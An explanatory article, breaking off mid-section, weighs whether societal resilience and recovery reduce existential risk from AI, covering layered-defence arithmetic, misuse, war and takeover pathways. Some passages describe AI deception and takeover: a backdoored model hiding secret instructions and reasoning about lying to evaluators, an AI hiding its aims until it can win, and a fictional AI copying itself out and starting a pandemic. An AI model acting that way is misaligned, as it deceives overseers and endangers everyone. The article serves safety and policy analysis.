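# Whether resilience and recovery measures reduce existential risk from AI

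## What resilience and recovery mean, and how AI could cause an existential catastrophe

Resilience and recovery measures are preparations for disasters that aren't prevented. They include backup power, food reserves, vaccine stockpiles, emergency plans, and plans for rebuilding a society after most of it has been destroyed. Governments and companies have long used such measures against floods, epidemics and war. Researchers who study AI risk ask whether they would also reduce existential risk, the chance that advanced AI ends humanity's future or permanently and severely limits it.

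Some people think making society harder to damage is one of the main defences against AI, since safeguards on the AI systems themselves may fail. Others think it would be useless against a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy. One argument for recovery in particular is that a civilisation that collapses and rebuilds gets another attempt at handling AI. People who disagree often have different disasters in mind, and they do not always mean the same thing by "resilience".

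### Existential catastrophe

The essay *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* traces the term "existential risk" to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He meant an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is therefore only one such outcome. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) names two others: an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia.

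For AI, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put the third form in terms of influence, which gives the following set:

- Human extinction: no living humans remain.
- Collapse without recovery: people survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- Permanent disempowerment: people are alive, perhaps numerous and well fed, but have lost for good any real say over civilisation's course.

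Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, classes an event as an existential catastrophe if it is about as bad as early extinction. One of her examples is a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level and from which advanced civilisation never re-emerges. Another is an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world. Greaves notes that philosophers dispute how bad extinction would be, and that people who reject extinction as the benchmark may still regard a permanent tyranny as a catastrophe of the same order.

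The last two forms are existential only if they are permanent. A disaster that kills billions is not existential if the survivors can restore a functioning civilisation and still govern it. Permanence is also hard to establish. Greaves imagines an observer just after a totalitarian takeover made possible by AI, who cannot know that the regime will last even though it looks unshakeable. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about collapse, arguing that a failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery will never come. Calling a collapse or a takeover existential is therefore partly a forecast of what people will be able to do afterwards.

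### Resilience and recovery

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "resilience" broadly, to mean society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Its examples for cyberattacks can be applied to a hospital. Two-step logins help the hospital resist an intruder. If one gets in and locks the files for ransom, a segmented network and backup machines help the hospital absorb the attack by limiting its spread and keeping the wards running. To recover, staff can rebuild the system from offline copies without paying the ransom. The hospital then adapts by reporting the incident and fixing the weakness that let the intruder in.

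Recovery starts after the damage, and one system's recovery can depend on another's. Bengio and colleagues recount that New York's airports resumed operations fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights continued to run late because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work.

Civilisational recovery means restoring a functioning civilisation that can steer its own future. Sienicki and Sienicki add that it need not bring back today's institutions or technologies. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, would judge a recovery partly by its speed and partly by whether humanity keeps its strategic options and its governments keep working. By those criteria, restoring electricity would not be enough if an AI were in charge.

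Other authors use "resilience" much more narrowly. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) quotes the United Nations' broad definition for disaster risk, but usually reserves the word for humanity's capacity to recover from a global catastrophe in a way that secures its long-term survival. Stocking an island with supplies might count as resilience in this sense, but securing a hospital's network would not. The broad use is common in AI policy. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, published that July, places even the monitoring of AI systems and the response to incidents under "Societal Resilience". Gruetzemacher's use differs from both, covering engineering that keeps an escaped AI containable and preparations that make an emergency shutdown of power or networks less harmful.

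People can seem to disagree about resilience when they are only using the word in different senses. Someone may doubt that bunkers would save anyone from a hostile AI but fully support screening orders for dangerous DNA, and both measures are called resilience. From here on, "resilience" on its own means the broad sense, and "the last layer" means the narrow one.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, then all at the University of Oxford, argue that few of the many processes that harm people could wipe out humanity, because a process would have to get through three layers of defence to do so.

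Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. People tend to notice, avoid and discourage activities that hurt them, so a dangerous process must either need little human help or get around this tendency. Response stops a catastrophe from becoming global. Once the harm is obvious, people may cooperate to limit it, unless the process hampers them or already has too much momentum. Resilience and recovery, the last layer, stop a global catastrophe from becoming permanent. People live all over the planet, some out of contact for months at a time or with several years' food stored, and a few survivors might be able to rebuild.

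Each layer has a probability of failing, and the chance of extinction from a given risk over some period, say up to 2100, is the product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Because g and e are conditional probabilities, multiplying the three factors gives the chance of extinction even if the layers do not fail independently.

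Suppose c = 0.2, g = 0.5 and e = 0.1, values chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. There is then a 20% chance of a catastrophe, a 50% chance that it spreads across the world if it happens, and a 10% chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of extinction. Halving any one of the three probabilities reduces that to 0.5%.

Equal cuts in percentage points are another matter. Taking 0.05 off each factor in turn, and leaving the other two alone, gives these results:

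| Change | New extinction probability |
|---|---|
| c from 0.2 to 0.15 | 0.75% |
| g from 0.5 to 0.45 | 0.9% |
| e from 0.1 to 0.05 | 0.5% |

This is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to compare proportional reductions and ask which factor they can halve the most times. That comparison alone doesn't determine how to divide a budget, because each layer gets harder to improve once the cheap measures have been used.

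The rule also implies that effort is wasted on a factor that can barely be lowered. The paper's example is a large asteroid strike. Scanning and deflection could lower c, and secure food production could lower e. But a strike big enough to count as a catastrophe is very likely to be global from the start, so g is close to 1 and little can be done to lower it. Suppose g were 0.98 and an expensive programme brought it down to 0.95. The extinction probability would fall by about 3%, whereas halving either c or e would cut it by 50%.

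A high factor can still be a good target. If a cheap measure could cut g from 0.98 to 0.49, it would reduce the risk as much as halving any other factor. The problem with the asteroid is that g is high and cannot be lowered. Much of the argument over AI is about whether the last layer's factor is also high and impossible to lower.

The model has limits, which its authors acknowledge. One activity may help at several layers, and work on one layer can damage another. For example, traffic restrictions during a pandemic may slow the disease but also slow research on a treatment that would stop it from being fatal. A first catastrophe can also weaken the defences against a second, so two in short succession could cause an extinction that neither would have caused alone.

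### An AI that kills to prevent interference

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify risks by how they get through each layer. One of their examples is an AI that improves itself rapidly and unexpectedly, then kills humans to stop them from interfering with its objectives. It looks quite different from an asteroid or a man-made plague:

| Case | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it threatens extinction |
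|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid strike with an impact winter | Natural: no human cause | Large: worldwide from the outset | Habitat: people cannot grow food |
| Terrorists release an engineered pathogen | Malicious: a small group intends harm | Cascading: many steps of infection | Vector: people carry it to one another |
| AI kills humans to pre-empt interference | Unseen: its makers do not know of the danger | Leverage: very few, very large steps | Agency: an actor sets out to reach everyone |

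The label "unseen" was reasonable in 2020, when, according to the paper, nobody knew of a machine-learning method that might produce such behaviour. It fits less well now. Bengio and colleagues devote a section to loss of control and report that most leading developers test new models for capabilities that could contribute to it. Loss of control is now at least closer to what the paper calls an "accident risk", a harm that people foresee but do not intend.

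The label for scaling depends on how AI is assumed to become dangerous. If a single algorithmic advance turns a harmless system into a dangerous one, the growth is by leverage and leaves few chances to intervene. The paper allows that the growth might instead cascade rapidly through many smaller steps. Cascades usually give people more chances to respond, but a fast enough one does not.

To kill everyone directly, a catastrophe must reach everyone. It can be everywhere at once, like a gamma-ray burst, or people can carry it with them, like a virus. Otherwise, it would reach every community only through extraordinary bad luck or because an actor, human or machine, is trying to reach them. This last case is "agency risk". Unlike an asteroid, such an actor may also anticipate survival plans and act against them.

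### From extinction to permanent loss

The formula covers only extinction. It includes collapse as a step towards extinction, in which a weakened humanity later succumbs to something that an advanced civilisation could have handled. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explicitly leave out other existential outcomes. This is too narrow for AI. If machines permanently held power over billions of living people, that outcome would add nothing to the risk the formula calculates.

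The last factor therefore has to become the chance that the loss is permanent, whichever of the three forms it takes. Sienicki and Sienicki set up their calculation this way, with one probability for a civilisation-scale catastrophe in place of c × g. They also add a separate term, because people might lose their influence permanently without any such catastrophe:

existential risk = (chance of a global catastrophe × chance that the loss is then permanent) + chance of permanent loss without such a catastrophe

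With the earlier figures, the chance of a global catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. If one such catastrophe in ten ends in extinction, as before, and two more in ten leave people alive but in permanent collapse or disempowerment, the widened last factor is 0.3 and the first part of the sum is 3%. Adding an equally arbitrary 2% for permanent loss without a catastrophe gives a total of 5%. Halving the last factor lowers the total only to 3.5%, because better survival and rebuilding after a disaster don't reduce the 2%.

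### Five pathways

AI could bring about these outcomes in at least five ways, which differ in who or what does the damage and in whether there is much visible damage.

1. Takeover by misaligned AI. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend and would not accept, and in a takeover such systems escape control and end up holding decisive power over humanity. Experts disagree widely about the odds, Bengio and colleagues report: some find the idea implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it could be.

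2. Misuse by people. A person, group or state uses AI to cause mass harm on purpose, for instance by designing and releasing a pathogen. In 2025 several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons.

3. War or infrastructure collapse brought on by AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between states could put nuclear decisions in the hands of machines, shorten the time for thought in a crisis and make each side fear that the other is pulling ahead. Collapse could also come without a war, as in Gruetzemacher's example of AI systems that compete for resources so fast that they exhaust energy supplies or financial liquidity before people can intervene.

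4. Gradual loss of influence. People and institutions hand over one decision after another, each time for sensible reasons, until they can no longer challenge the results or take the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone does not amount to this, since people may keep working ways to reverse it.

5. Seizure of power by a few people with AI. A small group uses AI to take control of a country or the world and shuts everyone else out for good. Some writers, according to Rendall and colleagues, have argued that reaching superintelligence first could let a state or even a private actor take over the world.

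"Loss of control" is a wider term than takeover and means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues separate an active form, in which AI systems undermine control, from a passive one, in which people come to rely on them too heavily. Gruetzemacher similarly separates adversarial from accidental loss of control, and counts gradual disempowerment as accidental. The first pathway is active or adversarial loss of control, and the fourth is passive or accidental.

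AI could help cause a catastrophic war without having any aims of its own. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. They also describe the worry that AI might leave an enemy unable to retaliate, either by finding its submarines and mobile missiles or by making a missile shield that nothing gets through. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues reply that fear of a first strike could make states quick to launch, whether or not the fear was justified. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe one nuclear war that ends in a nuclear winter and extinction, and another whose survivors never recover and later die out in a disaster that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided.

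The pathways also overlap. A terrorist group or a misaligned AI could use a pathogen as a weapon, but only in the AI case might a machine then search for survivors. Competition between states raises the risk of war, and it also raises the risk of AI takeover by encouraging states to take less care over safety. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state racing to superintelligence to dominate its rivals could lose control of the system, leaving the AI dominant instead.

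## The case that society's resilience is a main defence against AI risk

People who see resilience as a main defence usually begin with the limits of controlling AI developers. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call such controls "capability-modifying interventions". These act on what AI systems can do or who can get hold of them, and include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what users type, and regulating which models a company may release. Bernardi and colleagues expect them to become less effective over time.

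The main reason is the falling cost of training AI models. In 2020, the computing needed to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, according to an estimate the paper cites, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. If dangerous capabilities get cheaper in the same way, a government that wants to control them will have to monitor more and more small developers, and eventually perhaps private individuals. In the paper's view, this would be both impractical and undesirable.

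Safeguards can also fail while a capability is still expensive. Some developers release models without them, and people who can download a model can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Models also leak. Even when restrictions work, they limit legitimate uses, since a model that knows no virology can't teach it to medical students any more than it can help a bioterrorist with it.

Bernardi and colleagues would keep these controls. They recommend that companies release their most advanced models in stages, to give society more time to prepare. They call this preparation adaptation, which means changing society so that a given AI capability does less harm, without changing which capabilities exist or how they spread. They compare it to climate policy, where governments try to cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. According to the OECD, about 27% of climate finance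 goes to preparing for warming.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

The paper's framework has five steps: a developer creates a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Controls on developers act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three through avoidance, defence and remedy.

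One of the paper's examples is a terrorist attack on critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, using a language model that quickly finds and exploits weaknesses in software. States have already used cyberattacks, without AI, to cut off electricity in Ukrainian cities and damage nuclear facilities in Iran. If access to such models spreads, small groups might be able to do the same, and they may be more willing to try because they have less reason to fear retaliation.

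Avoidance makes the dangerous use less likely. Society can deny attackers something they need, or deter them with a credible threat of punishment. For the grid, this could mean better detection of intruders in its control systems, and international agreements that help countries track and prosecute cyberterrorists.

Defence is meant to make an attack fail if it goes ahead. The grid's operators could use AI to find and patch weaknesses before attackers reach them. They could also share information with other operators, so that when one company is attacked, the rest know about it.

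Remedy starts once the power is out. Hospitals with backup generators can keep treating patients, and engineers who have practised restarting the grid can restore it sooner. Compensation schemes spread the cost. The attack kills fewer people even though the attackers and their AI are unchanged.

Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures to prompt further thinking and make no claim about how well they would work. Their other two examples are election manipulation and a gradual handover of important decisions to AI.

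Most adaptation belongs to two of the three layers of defence, prevention and response. Avoidance and defence make a catastrophe less likely to start, while remedies can stop a local disaster from becoming global. Very little of the framework concerns survivors rebuilding after a collapse.

The paper uses "resilience" in a narrower sense, to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting. To adapt, a society must identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out, check whether it worked, and start again. This can be slow. Effective measures against smoking came decades after its harm was widely understood, and AI changes much faster than cigarettes did.

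### Resilience in place of restricted access

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rely on resilience instead of restricting access to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend resilience as "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks". They expect AI to spread through society much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and present this as the median outcome without giving it a probability. On slides about the work, Narayanan says the transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

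Austin ML Journal Club's summary *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) sorts the resilience policies in the paper of the same name into four categories. The first protects democratic institutions and civil society, the second builds the technical and political capabilities that effective defences require, and the third would help however AI develops. The fourth assumes that AI stays under human control, so its policies would be the first to lose their value if it did not.

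Kapoor and Narayanan defend the preference for resilience in a 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have been enormously expensive, but they were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Its core techniques are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the most advanced AI and what the public can use at a few months at most. To maintain a longer gap, governments would have to license new models and restrict those that anyone can download. Even then, a single breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat these controls and leave a society with few other defences.

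Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet and cause billions of dollars of damage, the successful response was to improve the software and pay people to report its flaws, rather than restrict access to computers. Automated tools that anyone could download have long been far better than people at finding certain software flaws. These tools ended up helping defenders, who had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in the early years 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also say that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today.

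Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to affect jobs slowly because companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before a new capability changes much. But they acknowledge that an attacker can skip all of that. Their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability (the offence-defence balance), not on AI spreading slowly.

If organisations are slow to adopt AI, defenders will be slow too, while attackers may have the same capability within months. A hospital that wants to use AI to secure its network, for example, has to find the money, change its procedures and train its staff. In that case, defenders would need a head start, either from temporary restrictions or from work that began before the threat appeared. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that short delays can help defenders prepare.

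They also acknowledge that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which they don't think the US federal government is good at. They suspect that restrictions on AI companies appeal to people partly because a president can impose them alone. Although resilience is less vulnerable to a single breakthrough than restricting access is, it can fail because dozens of organisations never do their part.

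### Why aligned AI might still leave a vulnerable world

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, also wants society to build up its defences, but he is much more worried. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he assumes that someone eventually builds superintelligence. He thinks the danger comes from the power it confers, whether people or machines wield it, so he disagrees with the many people who treat whether it would escape human control as the fundamental question.

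Nielsen builds on Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that there may be a technology that would devastate any civilisation that discovered it. He considers an extreme version, a "recipe for ruin" that is cheap and easy to make and could kill most or all of humanity. Nobody knows of one yet. He worries that superintelligence would find such recipes much sooner than people would, and that it would supply the expertise that apocalyptic groups have usually lacked. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had recruits with scientific training and made sarin gas, but its attacks killed dozens of people, far fewer than its leaders wanted.

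The usual answer is alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. An aligned system might refuse to help a cult, but unless one organisation dominated all the others, others would build superintelligence too, and an army or an open-source group might make different choices about which knowledge is too dangerous to share. Safeguards are also cheap to remove. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's finding that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

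Nielsen thinks that much alignment research has increased the danger. One alignment technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. It made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots, which helped make it a huge commercial success and encouraged the race towards superintelligence. He calls alignment a subsidiary goal and says companies will pursue it anyway because customers want well-behaved products.

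Nielsen compares AI safety to fire safety. Nobody can solve fire safety by designing a safe match, so the protection has to come from the surroundings. He cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and lost $55 billion to fire. Much of that protection is built into ordinary infrastructure, where people hardly notice it.

He therefore judges safety work by whether it makes AI companies more central or builds governance and defensive capacity elsewhere in society. He mentions several programmes that aim to do the latter, including Vitalik Buterin's proposal to speed up defensive technologies, but admits he can't see a complete path to success.

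The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objects that if a single superintelligence is going to dominate the world, people should focus on aligning it. Nielsen replies that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal and would still attract plenty of work without outside help. This reply addresses where an extra researcher should work, but it doesn't show that a well-defended society could do anything about a hostile, dominant superintelligence. Nielsen's argument is more convincing for a world in which many people and groups have access to powerful AI and no single system is in charge.

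### How well tested the measures are

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) lists measures that would help society resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to AI-related shocks. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences to help prevent a biological attack. If an attack happens anyway, early detection and quarantine can limit the outbreak, and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics allow a faster response. Afterwards, governments can strengthen international biosecurity rules.

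These examples come from threats other than AI. Research on disasters, health and climate suggests that such measures make societies less vulnerable and help them recover. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that the measures work for AI. Many are at an early stage or have never been systematically evaluated.

Funding is part of the problem, because resilience benefits almost everyone and no single company has enough reason to pay for it. The UK's AI Security Institute has awarded grants worth up to £4 million in total for protecting societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but technical work on AI resilience is only one of the causes that will share the money. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

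Google's AI agent Big Sleep searches for unknown software flaws and reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025, but a similar tool could help an attacker find such flaws. Bengio and colleagues therefore warn that research meant to improve resilience could sometimes increase the danger.

### Measuring a society's resilience

To rely on resilience, governments need a way to measure how much of it they have. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring three things. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as poor public health. Coping capacity is what a society can draw on straight after a shock, such as emergency services and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity consists of longer-term measures, such as training more cybersecurity workers or requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

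None of these can be observed directly, so the framework relies on indicators. The authors tried it on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. Some of their figures were:

| Category | Indicator | Australia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.5 | OECD average: 4.6 |
| Vulnerability | Infant deaths per 1,000 live births | 3.2 | OECD average: 4.0 |
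| Vulnerability | Businesses with 10 or more employees hit by cyberattacks | 30.5% | OECD average: 19.5% |
| Coping capacity | Software developers on GitHub | 1.8 million | 19th in the world |
| Adaptive capacity | Government bodies meeting required cybersecurity practices | 15% | None given |

The exercise identified some specific weaknesses. Australia did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, for instance, and only two of six Queensland hospitals surveyed had run training for chemical or biological incidents in the past year. But Gandhi and colleagues gave the country no overall score and couldn't say whether it was prepared, because they had no standard for adequate resilience and no comparable results from other countries.

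Some of the indicators are also rather weak. The paper uses the number of developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website, as a proxy for the number of cybersecurity professionals. It gives Australia's plan for chemical and biological incidents a B-minus against a NATO standard and credits the grade to "CLAUDE", presumably Anthropic's AI model.

The authors considered a category for loss of control but left it out because they lacked definitions clear enough to measure a society's capacity to deal with it. This omission is the framework's largest gap for existential risk.

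*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri et al., 2026) adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, which are systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. A company can increase society's vulnerability by putting agents into critical services, and can increase society's coping capacity by letting customers stop an agent that goes wrong. The researchers defined 16 indicators, searched 21 public Microsoft documents for related keywords and kept 142 relevant passages.

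They found that Microsoft's coverage was strongest where resilience fitted its product strategy, as with security products and controls on agents' identities. It was weaker where a commitment might conflict with commercial interests, including firm red lines, emergency shutdown and help for people harmed by an agent. The number of passages was a poor guide to the strength of coverage. Risk thresholds had 25 passages, more than any other indicator, yet red lines fixed in advance were among the weak areas.

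The study assesses only what Microsoft discloses, so Simons and colleagues could not check whether the company carries out the measures it describes or has others it keeps private. They suggest that future researchers test whether companies with better coverage have fewer or less severe incidents. Until someone does this, a good result shows that a company has published the right kinds of statements, but how much safer this makes people is unknown.

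### From ordinary harms to existential ones

One objection is that all this experience comes from disasters that societies survived. Software companies could learn from computer worms because they could still fix their software afterwards, but after an extinction or a permanent takeover there would be no chance to apply the lessons.

Nielsen makes this point even though he favours resilience. Dealing with problems as they arise has usually worked, and he expects it to keep working for a while, which will make people who worry about existential risk look wrong. But society might defend itself well in nearly every domain and still be ruined by the one that proves too difficult. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes their comparison with the past on similar grounds. It argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't show AI is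 continuous with earlier technologies, though it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct.

Some of the proposed remedies also assume that people are still in charge. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from important positions, much as competition authorities intervene against companies. That could work while the agencies had power over the AI systems, but it would fail in the existential case, where they had lost that power. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that some harms could become irreversible before society adapts.

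The best reply is that many existential catastrophes would require some of the same steps as ordinary ones. A terrorist who wants to start a pandemic needs biological materials, and so might a misaligned AI. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials help whether or not AI is behind the threat. If these measures stop an outbreak while it is still local, it cannot become an existential catastrophe. By the earlier formula, halving the chance that a catastrophe starts also halves the chance of extinction from it, even if the last layer of defence would have no effect.

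Work on present threats can also prepare people for worse ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says, for example, that managing the cyberthreats that followed Anthropic's Mythos model is crucial preparation for the next generations of AI. It concedes that preparing for unknown incidents is difficult. Gruetzemacher argues that resilience measures are highly tractable, whereas slowing AI development is politically contentious and nobody knows whether alignment is technically achievable.

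This reply is convincing for pandemics, cyberattacks and other disasters that people can recognise and interrupt, particularly those caused by human attackers with limited skill. It is much less convincing for an AI that can study society's defences and choose a route they leave unprotected.

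## The case that preparation is useless against a hostile superintelligence

Some people think society's defences would be pointless against an AI able to study them. The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth. Their chapter on a conflict with such an AI is titled "We'd Lose". They want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence because they believe humanity will essentially have lost once a hostile one exists.

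David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal's Mila lab and head of the nonprofit Evitable, answered a survey in January 2026 that asked what people should do to make society resilient to AI. Krueger (2026) objected that the questions seemed to assume humans would still exist. He thinks extinction could be more likely than not, and wrote that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He believes the main thing to do now is to ban the development of more powerful AI internationally.

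Taken literally, Krueger's sentence is about priorities. A flood barrier is worthless if everyone is dead, as are schools and pensions, but it doesn't follow that resilience has no effect on whether everyone dies. Krueger accepts that measures other than a ban may reduce the risk, though not to an acceptable level. To conclude that preparation is useless, one must also show that it couldn't change the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares offer reasons to think it couldn't.

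### The argument in four premises

Their writing, together with other work from MIRI, supports the following version of the argument:

1. A misaligned superintelligence can hide its intentions until it is strong enough to win.
2. It chooses its methods after seeing the defences people have built.
3. It can find methods that nobody has listed, so nobody has prepared for them.
4. It does not go away after it attacks, so there is no "after" in which people could recover.

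Therefore, no preparation changes the outcome unless it stops people from building the AI in the first place.

The argument assumes an AI that pursues goals persistently. MIRI's *The Problem* illustrates this with the chess program Stockfish, which always plays to win and immediately changes its plans when an opponent blocks them. Stockfish does this without any feelings about chess, and a superintelligence wouldn't need human-like desires either. MIRI expects AI companies to build goal-directed systems because customers want AI that can finish long, complicated tasks despite setbacks. But a system that works around every setback might treat people who interfere with it, or try to switch it off, as further setbacks, even if it didn't hate them. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people would die "as a side effect" while very smart machines rearranged the world for their own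 purposes.

The first premise, about hidden intentions, has some experimental support. MIRI cites Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" paper of January 2024, in which researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model hid them during evaluations and reasoned, rather incompetently, about when to lie so that its evaluators would release it. This shows that a model can keep an aim hidden through testing, though the researchers had put the aim there, so it isn't evidence that such aims arise on their own. Holden Karnofsky, in *Why Would AI Aim To Defeat Humanity?* on his blog Cold Takes, compares the problem to detecting a coup, since plotters do whatever will conceal their plans. He expects there to be some warning signs, but he expects them to be confusing.

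Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would make good use of a warning. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of their book's online supplement, they argue that a clumsy, visible AI disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, so people might draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a devastating pathogen, AI companies might say they must hurry to build better AI for pandemic defence. The supplement cites COVID-19 as a precedent. Experts could not rule out a laboratory leak as the cause, yet in August 2025 research that makes viruses more dangerous was continuing around the world with few restrictions. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, society can't count on learning how to defend itself through a series of smaller shocks.

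Together, the second and third premises suggest that a capable AI could find the weaknesses in a society's defences, or might bypass them altogether. It could find the weaknesses because most defences are public or leave traces in documents and on networks. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of the supplement, points out that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess most inventions of the following century. Its own guess at what an AI might invent is microscopic factories that copy themselves. Algae already do something similar, since they run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day.

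The book compares humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. More horses and better rations would help the regiment against other cavalry, but not against aircraft. How quickly an AI could turn ideas for new weapons into working ones is a separate question about physical limits.

The fourth premise is the most damaging to plans for recovery. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review in Lawfare, summarises the book's fictional takeover, in which an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic, makes itself superintelligent and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. The story is only meant as an example, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes, but it shows why stored food might be of little use. People who waited out the pandemic in a bunker would find the AI still there and using the land they needed.

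### Hazards and adversaries

An agent that wants no survivors can find out where shelters are, cut off their supplies or wait outside, whereas an asteroid won't change course to hit a shelter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the danger from such an agent agency risk.

Suppose a threat can arrive by any of three routes, and defences fail 10% of the time on two of them and 90% of the time on the third. A hazard that is equally likely to take any route gets through about 37% of the time. An adversary that knows the failure rates always takes the third route and gets through 90% of the time.

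| Change to the defences | Hazard gets through | Adversary gets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 90% |
| Halve failures on both strong routes | 33% | 90% |
| Cut failures on the weak route to 50% | 23% | 50% |

Suppose a hostile superintelligence can attack by three routes, two of them well defended and one poorly defended. It will choose the poorly defended route, so strengthening that defence is the only preparation that helps, but it helps a great deal. An adversary's ability to adapt is therefore not enough to make preparation useless, just as banks benefit from better locks even though thieves adapt. The argument also needs the premise that there is always another route people don't know about. If that is true, they can't defend that route, and a superintelligence that finds it can ignore the other three.

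The same reasoning fits the three-layer formula, p = c × g × e, where e again covers permanent loss of any kind. An AI that hides until it is ready leaves people little time to respond, which pushes g towards 1. An AI that counters survival plans and never leaves pushes e towards 1. If g and e are both 0.99 and c stays at the earlier 0.2, p is 19.6%, almost the same as c.

Halving c would then reduce the total to 9.8%, while refuges that lowered e from 0.99 to 0.98 would reduce it only to 19.4%. In these terms, the claim that preparation is useless means that g and e are close to 1 and that people can do little to lower them.

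It is easier to show that an adversary raises e than that it raises e this far. If e were 0.6 and preparation could halve it, the total would fall from 11.9% to 5.9%, the same as if c were halved. Even when the threat is an agent, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest measures for the last layer that would still work after infrastructure and social order had broken down, such as isolated, permanently occupied underground refuges. Whether an AI could find and destroy every refuge depends on how hard it is to kill everyone.

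### What has to be true of the AI

For g and e to be this high, the AI must be far more capable than people, people must have no comparably strong AI on their side, and the AI's control must last.

Malo Bourgon of MIRI described an extreme case on Clearer Thinking, in which an AI is as far above people in capability as people are above ants. He said such an AI would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the world. A stockpile or an emergency plan seems unlikely to help against that.

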